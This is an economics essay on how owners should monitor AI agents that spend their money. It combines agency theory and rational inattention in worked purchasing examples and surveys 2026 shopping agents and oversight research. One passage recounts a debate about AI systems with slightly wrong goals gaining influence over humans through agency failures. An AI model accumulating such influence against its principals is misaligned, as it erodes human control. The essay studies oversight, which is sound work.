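# Rational inattention and the economics of monitoring delegated spending

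## Delegated spending, agency costs and the price of attention

In delegated spending, one party spends another party's money. A purchasing clerk orders stock for an employer, a builder buys timber for a client, and software agents now order groceries for their subscribers. The owner of the money has to decide how closely to monitor the spending, which takes time they could use for something else. Two branches of economics bear on this decision. Agency theory studies what happens when one person acts on behalf of another, and the theory of rational inattention studies how people choose what to notice when noticing takes time and effort.

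The *owner* (economists say "principal") is the person or firm whose money is being spent, and the *agent* is whoever spends it on the owner's behalf, whether an employee, a contractor or an AI system. For example, an AI agent that buys supplies for a small firm might mostly order what the firm would have chosen, but occasionally buy a cartridge for the wrong printer, a needlessly expensive brand of paper, or a subscription when a single box would have done. A purchase is *divergent* if the owner would have refused or changed it had they examined it, whether it was an honest mistake or a self-serving choice, and whether or not anyone ever finds out. *Undetected divergence* is the number of divergent purchases that go unnoticed, given per thousand purchases unless a total is specified.

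A few symbols save repetition later:

- *p*, the divergence rate, is the share of the agent's purchases that are divergent before anyone checks them.
- *L*, the loss, is what one undetected divergent purchase costs the owner. For the small firm it is $40.
- *k*, the checking cost, is what the owner pays in time or money to examine one purchase fully. For the small firm it is $1, and a full check always catches the problem in time.
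- *m*, the audit rate, is the share of purchases the owner examines, picking them at random.
- *λ* (lambda), the price of attention, is what one unit of information about a purchase costs the owner. It matters once the owner can glance at an order instead of examining it fully.

### Why the best amount of monitoring leaves a loss

A principal-agent problem arises when an agent's choices differ from those the owner would make and the owner cannot see and correct them without effort or expense. Adam Smith noticed the problem in 1776 in joint-stock companies, whose directors he did not expect to guard other people's money as anxiously as partners guard their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and divides the cost of having an agent into three parts.

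Monitoring cost is what the owner spends to keep the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring, along with checking what the agent did, so a $200 cap on each order qualifies. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to reassure the owner, for instance by paying for an outside audit or accepting limits on what it may decide alone. Residual loss is the money the owner still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the owner best. They measure this loss after both sides have chosen their best levels of monitoring and bonding, an important condition they state in a footnote.

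Their worked case is a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it to outside shareholders. While the manager owns everything, a dollar of company money spent on a plush office costs the manager a dollar. With only a 60 percent stake it costs 60 cents, so the manager buys more plushness. The shareholders can spend an amount M on monitoring to hold these perks, F, down. Jensen and Meckling assume that each extra dollar of monitoring reduces the perks by less than the dollar before it did. The value of the firm is then

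V = V₀ − F(M) − M

where V₀ is what the firm would be worth with no perks and no monitoring. V peaks where one more dollar of monitoring cuts the perks by exactly a dollar. Past that point the shareholders would pay more to remove a perk than the perk costs them, so some perks stay. (The contract in the model stops a little short even of this, because the manager enjoys the perks and agrees to less monitoring.)

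The small firm doesn't have to bargain over a manager's tastes, but it reaches the same result. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a month and 30 are divergent. The firm knows from experience that 20 of these fall among 100 orders from new suppliers, 5 among 100 orders for spare parts, and 5 among 800 routine orders. Checking the new suppliers costs $100 and saves $800. Checking the spare parts costs $100 and saves $200. Checking the routine orders would cost $800 and save $200, so the firm leaves them alone. It spends $200 on checks and bears a residual loss of $200 from the five divergent orders it misses, for a total of $400. Catching every divergent order would have cost $1,000.

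### Where rational inattention came from

Rational inattention comes from macroeconomics. Prices and other economic quantities respond to news late and slowly, even when the news is public, and Christopher Sims of Princeton sought an explanation in people's limited capacity to process information. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. He borrowed the measure of capacity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which engineers use to work out how much a telephone line or radio link can carry. The resulting behaviour looks much like that in older models where people see noisy signals or face a cost of changing course. Sims (2010) still described the approach as young in *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*. One can state the limit as a fixed capacity or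 as a price, λ, which *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) equates with the value of a manager's attention in its other uses, so λ is high for an owner with a great deal else to do.

A careless owner misses things at random or because they are dull, whereas a rationally inattentive owner makes mistakes mostly where they cost little. Sims (2005), in *Rational Inattention*, counted this as the advantage over simply assuming that people observe the world with some error, since the theory derives the form of the error from the problem the person is trying to solve. Rational inattention is closer to Anthony Downs's "rational ignorance", from *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Downs's voter does not study an issue because one vote hardly ever changes a result, so the effort would outweigh the benefit. Rational ignorance concerns whether to learn, and rational inattention adds how much to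 learn and about what. An owner may therefore look at the price on every order but read the small print on very few.

### The argument and the three things "grow" can mean

Put agency theory and rational inattention together and they suggest an uncomfortable conclusion about agents that keep getting better:

1. Examining a purchase costs the owner something.
2. The expected benefit of examining it falls as the agent improves, because the check is less likely to find anything.
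3. An owner who weighs one against the other therefore examines fewer purchases, or examines them less closely, and below some divergence rate (the *checking threshold*) stops altogether.
4. Divergent purchases among those left unexamined go through, so undetected divergence may grow.

The first two premises are close to arithmetic. The third assumes that the owner knows roughly how good the agent is and acts on that knowledge. The argument can fail at the fourth, because the improvement in the agent that persuades the owner to check less also leaves fewer bad purchases to miss. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much the owner was checking beforehand and partly on what is being counted.

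Suppose no order looks more suspect than another, so the small firm checks either all of them or none. With an agent whose divergence rate is 5 percent, a thousand unchecked orders would lose the firm $2,000, so it pays $1,000 to check them all. A new version of the agent lowers the rate to 1 percent. A thousand unchecked orders would now lose the firm $400, but checking them would still cost $1,000, so the firm stops checking. Later, it is pleased enough with the agent to give it five times as many orders.

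| | Orders a month | Orders checked | Undetected per thousand | Undetected in total | Checking cost plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, 5% divergent | 1,000 | All | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| New agent, 1% divergent | 1,000 | None | 10 | 10 | $400 |
| New agent, more delegation | 5,000 | None | 10 | 50 | $2,000 |

When the firm stops checking, the owner's overall cost falls by more than half, even though more bad orders per purchase go undetected. The undetected rate alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether the firm is better off. When the firm then delegates more, the rate stays the same but the number of undetected bad orders rises fivefold. Overall cost rises to twice its original level, though the cost per order has fallen from a dollar at the start to 40 cents. Whether the firm is worse off at that stage depends on what the extra 4,000 orders were worth to it.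 Even the initial rise in the undetected rate is not certain, because in a firm that had never checked its orders, the new agent would have lowered the rate from 50 per thousand to 10.

### Agents that buy things in late 2026

Agents of this kind are already on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases. It first reserved them for a $100 plan, then opened them on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI credited efficiency gains, saying that on harder everyday tasks one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as the model it first used. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes business plans in the rollout, so small firms can use Dots too. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had reached the top of the App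 Store in September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*.

For now, both OpenAI and Meta require a person to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that Dots use, requires a security check every time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI kept the approval step when it extended Wallet to its $20 subscribers in the US, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. Meta also asks for a separate approval each time, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a card. But owners can approve a purchase without examining it. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a pair of shoes in the wrong size at the correct price, where the total looks plausible.

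OpenAI does not expect the approval step to last in its present form. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within preset limits on amount, category or period. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, supports this change because she thinks an agent that needs approval for everything is only a quicker checkout. But her article *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) also describes how delegation could go wrong. In her example, an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, although the user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered. A spending limit would not stop such divergent purchases, and the rules on who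 bears the loss are unsettled.

Some divergence may come from the interests of the company behind the agent. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Meta plans to earn transaction fees from Muse, which would give it a stake in what people buy and where. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch.

How far people will accept delegated spending is less clear. Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, and Steele lists companies that are shutting agents out, including Amazon and United Airlines. But stated distrust is weak evidence of what people will do after a few months of correct orders, and research on other kinds of AI agent suggests that people do loosen their oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2 percent of the software practitioners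 surveyed reported letting an agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. A person cannot closely supervise hundreds of agents, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, which is close to what the third premise predicts. But they could also keep approving an agent's actions without thinking about the content, and some had let their oversight slip without noticing at the time. Rational inattention explains this second finding poorly, because it describes an owner who chooses where to look, not one whose attention drifts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of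 the Loop* (2026) adds that people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Checking only the plan takes little effort and may be sensible, provided the plan and the action seldom differ.

### The older dispute about agency theory and AI

In 2019 and 2020, well before AI agents began making purchases, people argued on internet forums about whether agency theory applies to AI. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), had described a scenario in which AI systems with slightly wrong goals gain influence while doing useful work, and end up with more say over the future than humans have. The economist Robin Hanson took this for a gigantic agency failure. It would require agents to collect enormous *agency rents*, the gains an agent can extract because its interests differ from the principal's and monitoring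 is imperfect, but economists' models of agency usually produce modest ones. Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough. The harm would come later, from what the systems did with the influence they had built up, and agency models don't cover that stage.

Others doubted that the models provided much evidence either way. Most assume that someone can enforce the contract, which Stuart Armstrong thought might not be true for advanced AI. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but the accidents people feared involved actions nobody had foreseen. Hanson replied that such unawareness is common in ordinary agency relations and that theorists could add it to their models. Economists consulted on the point expected to learn little from doing so, because the conclusions of such a model follow almost immediately from its assumptions. Few models make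 the agent smarter than the principal, and researchers who searched for them and asked several contract theorists found two papers.

Imperfect monitoring does not guarantee the agent some rent, as a reader pointed out in correcting one side of the debate. An owner who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or who has many agents competing for the job, may leave the agent with none. Rent also differs from residual loss. When the supply agent orders the wrong cartridge, the small firm loses $40 and the agent gains nothing. Fierce competition among AI agents could therefore push rents to zero without preventing many of those $40 losses.

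Buying supplies is also a much easier case for agency theory than the futures Christiano and Hanson debated. The firm knows roughly what its agent can do, can cap what it spends, and can replace it next month. An agent that also reads the firm's email and holds its passwords fits agency models less well.

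## When checking a purchase is worth its cost

Suppose the small firm knows its agent's divergence rate, p, and wants to minimize the total cost of checks and missed mistakes. (An owner who misjudges p will check too much or too little even with the right method.) How much the firm should check depends on how the cost of a check rises with its thoroughness. A phone call to the person who needs the cartridge may establish whether the purchase is right for a fixed cost, while reading through a long itinerary only improves the chance of spotting a mistake. With some kinds of check, but not others, a better agent can lead to more undetected divergence.

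### A full check at a fixed price

Take the firm's $1 check, which always works. If the firm checks a share m of its orders at random, its cost per order is

mk + (1 − m)pL

The first term is what it pays for checks, and the second is the expected loss on orders it lets through. Plotted against m this is a straight line, so the cheapest point lies at one end. If pL is more than k, every extra check saves more than it costs and the firm should check everything. If pL is less than k, every check loses money and the firm should check nothing. The two are equal at the checking threshold,

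p = k/L

which for the small firm is $1 divided by $40, or 2.5 percent.

The threshold explains why the firm earlier checked its orders from new suppliers and for spare parts but not its routine orders, of which only about 0.6 percent were divergent. The threshold is lower when a mistake would cost more. If a wrong laptop would cost the firm $400, a $1 check pays as long as the agent gets more than one laptop in 400 wrong. If a wrong box of pens would cost $4, the agent would have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time. A firm can therefore sensibly check every laptop an agent orders and let it buy pens unsupervised.

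Under this rule, undetected divergence can rise when the agent improves. It is zero while the agent's error rate is above 2.5 percent, because the firm checks every order. Once the rate falls just below that, the firm stops checking, and about 25 bad orders in every thousand go through. After that, each mistake the agent avoids means one fewer bad order goes through. The jump costs the firm almost nothing, because checking a thousand orders costs $1,000 and so do 25 missed mistakes.

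### Effort that improves the odds

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied a boss who can overrule a subordinate but must first learn enough about a project to know when to. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the options does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority. An owner who taps "approve" on a payment without reading the order is in the same position, so compulsory approval guarantees the owner only formal authority.

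In the model, the boss chooses a probability E of becoming fully informed, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply. The boss's preferred project is worth B. The subordinate's preferred project is worth only αB to the boss on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. If e is the probability that the subordinate has found a project to propose, the boss's payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

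Being informed is worth (1 − eα)B to the boss, who should keep learning until the cost of a little more certainty equals its benefit. Bosses therefore supervise more closely when more is at stake, and less closely when the subordinate's interests are closer to their own.

To apply this to purchases, let the agent always have an order to propose, so that e is 1. Read 1 − α as the divergence rate p, and B as the loss L. An informed look at an order is then worth pL. With the simple cost cE²/2, a little more E costs c times E, and the best level of checking is

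E = pL/c

(up to a maximum of 1). Undetected divergence is p(1 − E), or p(1 − pL/c).

If c is $4, catching half of the divergent orders costs 50 cents per order, and catching all of them costs $2 per order. When 5 percent of the agent's orders diverge, the firm catches half of those and misses 25 per thousand orders. When 2 percent diverge, it catches only a fifth but misses 16, because there are fewer to catch. When 1 percent diverge, it catches a tenth and misses 9.

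As the divergence rate increases, undetected divergence rises to a peak and then falls. If the agent is bad, the firm watches closely, and an improvement leads it to relax so much that more mistakes go undetected. If the agent is already good, the firm hardly watches, so relaxing further makes little difference and an improvement means fewer undetected mistakes. The peak is at p = c/2L, which is 5 percent here, and its height is c/4L, or 25 per thousand. This equals the height of the jump with the full check only because c happens to be four times k.

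Under this formula the firm always checks a little, because the first bit of attention takes almost no effort. Even when p is only 0.3 percent, it catches 3 percent of the mistakes. By contrast, in a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model where investigating a project delays it, the boss approves without checking if the two parties' interests are close enough. The formula also implies that the firm catches every mistake once p reaches 10 percent. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the last step to certainty takes infinite effort, so even a very attentive owner would miss a few bad orders.

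They also let one boss supervise several subordinates, with a cost that depends on the boss's total attention. If the small firm's owner had to watch four such agents, each with a divergence rate of 2 percent, she would catch 5 percent of each agent's mistakes instead of 20 percent, and 19 mistakes per thousand purchases would get through instead of 16. In their model this overload has a benefit, because an overloaded boss overrules subordinates less often, and subordinates who expect to be overruled less put more effort into finding good projects. That could matter with a human buyer, but it is much less obvious that a software agent would search less thoroughly for cartridges because the firm might reject its choice.

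### Looking for a mistake that may not be there

Checking can also mean searching for a problem when the owner doesn't know where it is or whether there is one. The mathematics of such searches comes from Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy in the 1940s, which first appeared in a confidential report. In *The Theory of Search*, Koopman (1957) set out the part on how best to distribute search effort.

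The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, derives the basic formula from an observer following an irregular path over an area. Divide the path into many short pieces, each of which sweeps a small part of the area. Multiply together the chances of missing the target on every piece, and the probability of finding it comes out as

1 − e^(−C)

where C is the total area swept divided by the area to be searched. An observer who sweeps as much water as the area contains finds the target 63 percent of the time, because the path crosses some patches twice and misses others. Twice the effort raises this to 86 percent.

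Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied the formula to people checking drafts written by AI, and it carries over to purchases. Let s be the average cost of finding a mistake that is there. For the small firm, say that this takes a minute and that a minute of the owner's time is worth 40 cents. Spending a dollar per order on looking would then catch about 92 percent of the mistakes, so a determined search is nearly as good as the full check. An owner who spends V on each order faces a total cost of

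V + pL·e^(−V/s)

The second term is the expected loss from mistakes the owner has not found. Another moment of looking is worthwhile as long as that loss is greater than s, so the owner should stop when it has fallen to s. At that point, mistakes get through at a rate of s/L, which is 40 cents divided by $40, or 1 percent.

When checking is worthwhile, the share of bad orders that get through does not depend on the agent's divergence rate, p. The owner should check a worse agent's orders for longer, but only until undetected divergence falls to the same level. If p is 10 percent, the small firm should spend about 2.3 minutes on each order and catch nine mistakes in ten. If p is 5 percent, it should spend 1.6 minutes, and if p is 2 percent, 42 seconds. In all three cases, ten bad orders per thousand get through. Once p is down to 1 percent, the firm should not check at all, and below that,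 undetected divergence falls along with p.

Lijo's Proposition 2 states that undetected divergence is the smaller of the error rate, p, and a fixed floor. In Lijo's example, a mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and wastes ten hours if it goes undetected. The floor is then about 0.85 percent. While an AI system's error rate is above the floor, improving the system makes the work faster but no more accurate, and each tenfold improvement saves the same amount of checking time.

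The least reliable part of this result is that the undetected rate stays exactly constant as the AI improves. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the rate drifted. It also changes if the owner stops looking after finding the first mistake, instead of spending a set time on every order. With a 1 percent floor, undetected divergence would then rise slightly as the agent improved, from 9.1 per thousand with a 10 percent agent to 9.9 with a 2 percent one. Real searches can also end, because an order for paper has perhaps half a dozen details and the owner can check them all. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the reviewer missed nothing when it had looked up every line. The search formula is better suited to a family holiday, which has many more ways to go wrong.

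In the same theory, the full check is the opposite extreme from random search. If a searcher sweeps in parallel lines and never overlooks anything within range, the chance of success rises in a straight line with search effort until it reaches 100 percent. This leads back to the rule of checking everything or nothing. According to the Coast Guard guide, Koopman thought real searches fell between these extremes. An owner with a good checklist is closer to the full check, and one who skims the order is closer to the random search.

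### What happens as the agent improves

The table gives undetected purchases per thousand for the small firm.

| Divergence rate | Full check (k = $1) | Effort (c = $4) | Search (1% floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |

The columns differ partly because a dollar buys more checking with some methods than with others. A dollar spent on every order catches all the mistakes with the full check, 92 percent with the search and 71 percent with the effort formula. The changes down each column are more informative. A better agent can raise undetected divergence over part of the range with the full check or the effort formula, but never with the search.

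Undetected divergence is limited even where it grows. An owner who can buy a perfect check for k will not accept an expected loss above k on any order, because the check would cost less. Undetected divergence therefore stays at or below k/L. The limit is c/(4L) with the effort formula and s/L with the search. Each limit is a cost of checking divided by the cost of a mistake. Undetected divergence also cannot exceed p, because a mistake must occur before it can be missed, so a good enough agent reduces it to almost zero even if the owner never checks.

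The owner's overall cost follows a simpler course. These are the checking costs and losses together for a thousand orders:

| Divergence rate | Full check | Effort | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,321 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,044 |
| 2% | $800 | $720 | $677 |
| 1% | $400 | $380 | $400 |
| 0.3% | $120 | $118 | $120 |

Cost falls at every step except the first one with the full check, where the firm checks everything in both cases and pays the same $1,000. Cost cannot rise when the agent improves, because the firm can always keep its old routine, paying the same for checks and missing no more mistakes than before. It switches to a lighter routine only if that lowers its total cost further. This holds whatever the shape of these formulas, as long as the number of orders and the loss from each mistake stay the same.

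It also requires the person who decides how much to check to bear the whole cost of mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a job by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The worker's gains and losses differ from the employer's. In an example using the paper's default values, the worker cannot spot the AI's errors and succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, with 2 units of effort. If the AI succeeds 55 percent of the time, the worker is better off doing the job by hand. At 65 percent, the worker is better off handing it over, because the saving in effort outweighs the worker's share of the extra failures. The employer's payoff then drops from 6.9 to 4.9, and does not recover until the AI succeeds about 73 percent of the time. The small firm avoids this problem if its owner does the checking,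 but may not if a clerk does it.

### Higher stakes and cheaper checks

Suppose the loss from a bad order doubles to $80, or alternatively that every kind of check becomes half as expensive. Either change has the same effect on undetected divergence, because only the ratio of checking cost to stakes matters. The effect on the firm's bill is quite different. With a 2 percent agent and a thousand orders:

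| | Full check | Effort | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected, originally | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Undetected, after either change | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Total cost, originally | $800 | $720 | $677 |
| Total cost, stakes doubled | $1,000 | $1,280 | $955 |
| Total cost, checks at half price | $500 | $640 | $477 |

Higher stakes make the owner more careful, but only cheaper checks lower the maximum dollar loss per order. With the full check, losses from undetected purchases can reach $1 per order whether each mistake costs $40 or $80, because doubling the cost of a mistake halves the number of mistakes the firm will tolerate.

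Making checks cheaper doesn't always reduce the time or money spent on checking. With the search and an agent that errs on 2 percent of purchases, the firm spends $277 on checking both before and after the price halves, but it catches three-quarters of the mistakes instead of half. With an agent that errs on 1 percent, the firm doesn't check at the original price. At half the price, it spends $139 on checking and cuts undetected mistakes from ten per thousand purchases to five. Lijo makes the same point about AI drafts: cheaper checking shortens the working day only when the error rate is well above the floor, but it reduces total cost whenever checking is already worthwhile. An approval screen that showed which printer a cartridge fits could therefore prevent more undetected mistakes than a modest improvement in the agent, since the improvement would mainly save the owner time.

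### Mistakes that carry over to the next step

So far each order has stood alone, and one mistake has not led to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the same all-or-nothing rule for reviewing an AI agent's actions and then drops that assumption. The more actions go unreviewed, the more harm each one does, because errors pass from one unreviewed action to the next. In the small firm's symbols, the best share to leave unreviewed becomes

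(k − pL)/(2βpL)

where β measures how strongly errors spread and the result must lie between 0 and 1. Checking now has a middle course even if each check works perfectly. In the worked cases, an owner should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them when it is four-fifths. The small firm's 2 percent agent is at four-fifths, with an expected loss of 80 cents against a $1 check. If its mistakes spread as they do in that example, the firm should go from checking nothing to checking nearly everything. The strength of the spread is an illustration, not an estimate, and most orders for supplies have little to do with each other. But an agent that recorded the wrong printer model could go on ordering the wrong cartridges for months.

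The spread of errors is easier to see within a single task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked when an agent working through many steps should pause for confirmation. They first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. When something looked wrong, people typically went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. The researchers assigned a time to each of these stages, then worked backwards from the final step to calculate which pauses would minimise the expected total time.

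They tested the resulting schedule on 48 people, using simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate pauses cut the average time to finish a task correctly by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The pauses cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted mistake, so the average saving would be smaller with an agent that rarely made mistakes.

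The schedule also has fewer pauses as the agent improves. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, it pauses after nearly every step when each step has at most a 70 percent chance of being right. At 99 percent, only the final check remains. Pauses are further apart if confirming takes longer, and they cluster around steps where the agent is prone to error. Checking responds to reliability and checking cost in the same way in the purchase models, but here the changes affect only the owner's time. The model assumes that the final check finds any remaining mistake, so no divergence goes undetected.

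That assumption did not always hold even in the preliminary study, where participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. With hotels, part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as an error, since an agent might pick a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. People were also poor judges of where they needed to check. They expected fewer pauses for tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents frequently got those wrong. In the main experiment, pauses saved the largest share of time on shopping tasks, about 17 percent.

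## The rational-inattention model of how closely to look

The phone call, the skim and the search each fixed in advance what an owner would learn from a dollar of checking. An owner reviewing an order has more freedom. She can read the price and skip the delivery date, look closely only at new suppliers, or glance at the picture and move on. The rational-inattention model lets her choose any way of looking, however sloppy or exact, at a cost of λ per unit of information. Solving the model gives the best way to look and how often it misses a divergent purchase.

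### Measuring what a glance reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, describes it as the amount of "missing information" in a probability distribution. It can be calculated as average surprise, where the surprise of an event with probability q is ln(1/q), which is zero for a certain event and grows as the event gets rarer. For the small firm's agent, whose orders are divergent 2 percent of the time, a fine order has a surprise of 0.02 and a divergent order has a surprise of 3.9. Weighting these by 98 and 2 percent gives an entropy of 0.098 nats. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit, so an order from this agent holds about a seventh as much uncertainty.

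Mutual information is the amount by which a look reduces entropy on average. Suppose the owner's glance sorts a thousand of these orders into 958 that look fine and 42 that look wrong. About 0.6 percent of the first pile and a third of the second are in fact divergent. Before she looks, the entropy for each order is 0.098 nats. It falls to 0.037 for an order that looks fine but rises to 0.64 for one that looks wrong, because she is now less sure whether that order is divergent. The average over all thousand orders is 0.063, so the glance reduced entropy by 0.035 nats per order. If λ is $10 per nat, it cost her 35 cents per order.

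To explain why attention would have a price of this form, Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, suggest thinking of someone who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each. The entropy cost is then proportional to the number of questions the person expects to ask. A question may cover a whole batch ("is anything wrong with these thirty orders?"), so a nearly predictable order can take much less than one question on average. A thousand orders from the 2 percent agent hold 141 bits of entropy, so in principle about 141 well-chosen questions would sort them all. At $10 per nat that comes to $980, or 98 cents an order, close to the $1 cost of a full check.

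The two prices don't stay close. Certainty would cost $3.25 an order with a 10 percent agent and 20 cents with a 0.3 percent agent, whereas a phone call costs a dollar either way. As Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the cost of the same signal depends on what the person believed beforehand, and critics have faulted the model for this. That dependence is reasonable for an owner who can check orders in batches, but it makes supervising a reliable agent look too cheap for an owner who has to ring a colleague about each order.

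The price also depends on how the information reaches the owner. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets λ vary with the setting, because a clearly organised description takes less effort to learn from. The $10 here is an assumption chosen to keep the comparison with the full check fair.

### Approve or query

The owner either approves or queries each purchase. Approving an order that is fine costs nothing, and approving a divergent one costs L, which is $40. Querying a divergent order stops it in time. Querying one that is fine costs r, say $4, because somebody waits longer for the paper and the owner sends a pointless message. Let a be the share of divergent purchases among those she approves, and b the share among those she queries. A wider gap between a and b means she sorts purchases better, which takes more attention.

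A reviewer who can only approve or reject orders needs to sort them into just two groups. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person never acquires two different signals that lead to the same action. If the reviewer would approve an order whether it was "probably fine" or "certainly fine", telling the two apart would take attention without changing her decision.

Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, derive the conditions that fix a and b. Take a possible truth about the order and ask how likely it is in each pile. The ratio of the two likelihoods must equal e raised to the difference in payoff between the two actions, divided by λ. If the order is divergent, querying beats approving by L, so

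b/a = e^(L/λ)

If the order is fine, approving beats querying by r, so

(1 − a)/(1 − b) = e^(r/λ)

Solving the pair gives

a = (e^(r/λ) − 1)/(e^((r+L)/λ) − 1)

b = a·e^(L/λ)

For the small firm, a is 0.61 percent and b is 33.4 percent, so about two queries in three are needless. That is sensible when a needless query costs a tenth as much as a missed mistake. The owner never reduces a to zero while she still approves anything, because the marginal cost of reducing it rises without limit as a approaches zero.

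The divergence rate p appears in neither formula. Caplin and Dean explain why with a graph of two humped curves. One shows, for every belief the owner could end up with, the payoff from approving minus the information cost of that belief. The other shows the same for querying. The best strategy is given by the straight line that rests on top of both curves, touching them at a and b. A change in p moves the owner along this line but doesn't move the line itself, so a and b stay the same. They call this property *locally invariant posteriors*, where a posterior is the belief someone holds after looking.

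What p does decide is how many orders go into each pile. The two piles together must contain a share p of divergent orders, so the owner approves a share (b − p)/(b − a), and undetected divergence is

a(b − p)/(b − a)

This holds when p is between a and b. She approves everything without looking when p is below a, and queries everything without looking when p is above b. The checking threshold in this model is therefore a.

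The agent's record also affects how the owner treats a particular mistake. If A is the share of all orders she approves, Matějka and McKay's main theorem gives her probability of approving a divergent one as

A·e^(−L/λ)/(A·e^(−L/λ) + 1 − A)

She misses a wrong cartridge 4 percent of the time when the order comes from the 10 percent agent, but 60 percent of the time when the same order comes from a 1 percent agent.

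### How undetected divergence rises and then falls

These are the results for the small firm, with λ at $10 per nat:

| Divergence rate | Queried per thousand | Divergent orders caught | Undetected per thousand | Attention cost per order | Total cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 287 | 96% | 4.4 | $1.16 | $2,098 |
| 5% | 134 | 89% | 5.3 | $0.81 | $1,378 |
| 2% | 42 | 71% | 5.9 | $0.35 | $701 |
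| 1% | 12 | 40% | 6.0 | $0.12 | $390 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 0% | 3.0 | $0 | $120 |

(Total cost includes attention, needless queries and missed mistakes.)

The claim that undetected divergence grows as the agent improves is true in this model over a wide range. Undetected divergence rises from 4.4 per thousand with a 10 percent agent to a ceiling of 6.1 when p reaches a, while spending on attention falls to nothing. Throughout that range, 0.61 percent of what the owner approves is divergent, so the total rises only because she approves more.

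Undetected purchases rise slowly as the agent improves, though, and fall quickly once the owner stops looking. While she is still looking, each percentage point of improvement adds about 0.2 undetected purchases per thousand. Once she has stopped, each point would remove ten. As the agent goes from 33 percent divergent to 0.61 percent, undetected purchases rise by six per thousand, and eliminating the last 0.61 points removes all six. The owner's overall cost falls throughout, as it did with the simpler cost assumptions.

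The ceiling depends heavily on λ. If λ were $20 per nat, the ceiling would be about 28 per thousand, so a busier owner could lose far more in missed mistakes than a better agent saves.

### Which spending goes unwatched

Suppose the agent also buys stationery, where a wrong item costs $5 and a needless query costs $1. With λ still at $10, a is 12.8 percent and b is 21.1 percent. The owner therefore does not look at stationery orders if the agent gets no more than about one in eight wrong.

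At a divergence rate of 12 percent, a thousand stationery orders would contain 120 wrong items, all unnoticed, and cost the firm $600. If an agent with a 2 percent divergence rate placed a thousand cartridge orders, six mistakes would go unnoticed, costing about $234. Stationery would account for most of the unnoticed mistakes and most of the money lost to them, even though each mistake costs the least there.

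With the full check, she tolerated an expected loss of up to $1 an order in every category. Here she tolerates up to 64 cents on stationery but only 24 cents on cartridges. A nat of information costs $10 in both cases, but it saves her less when only $5 is at stake.

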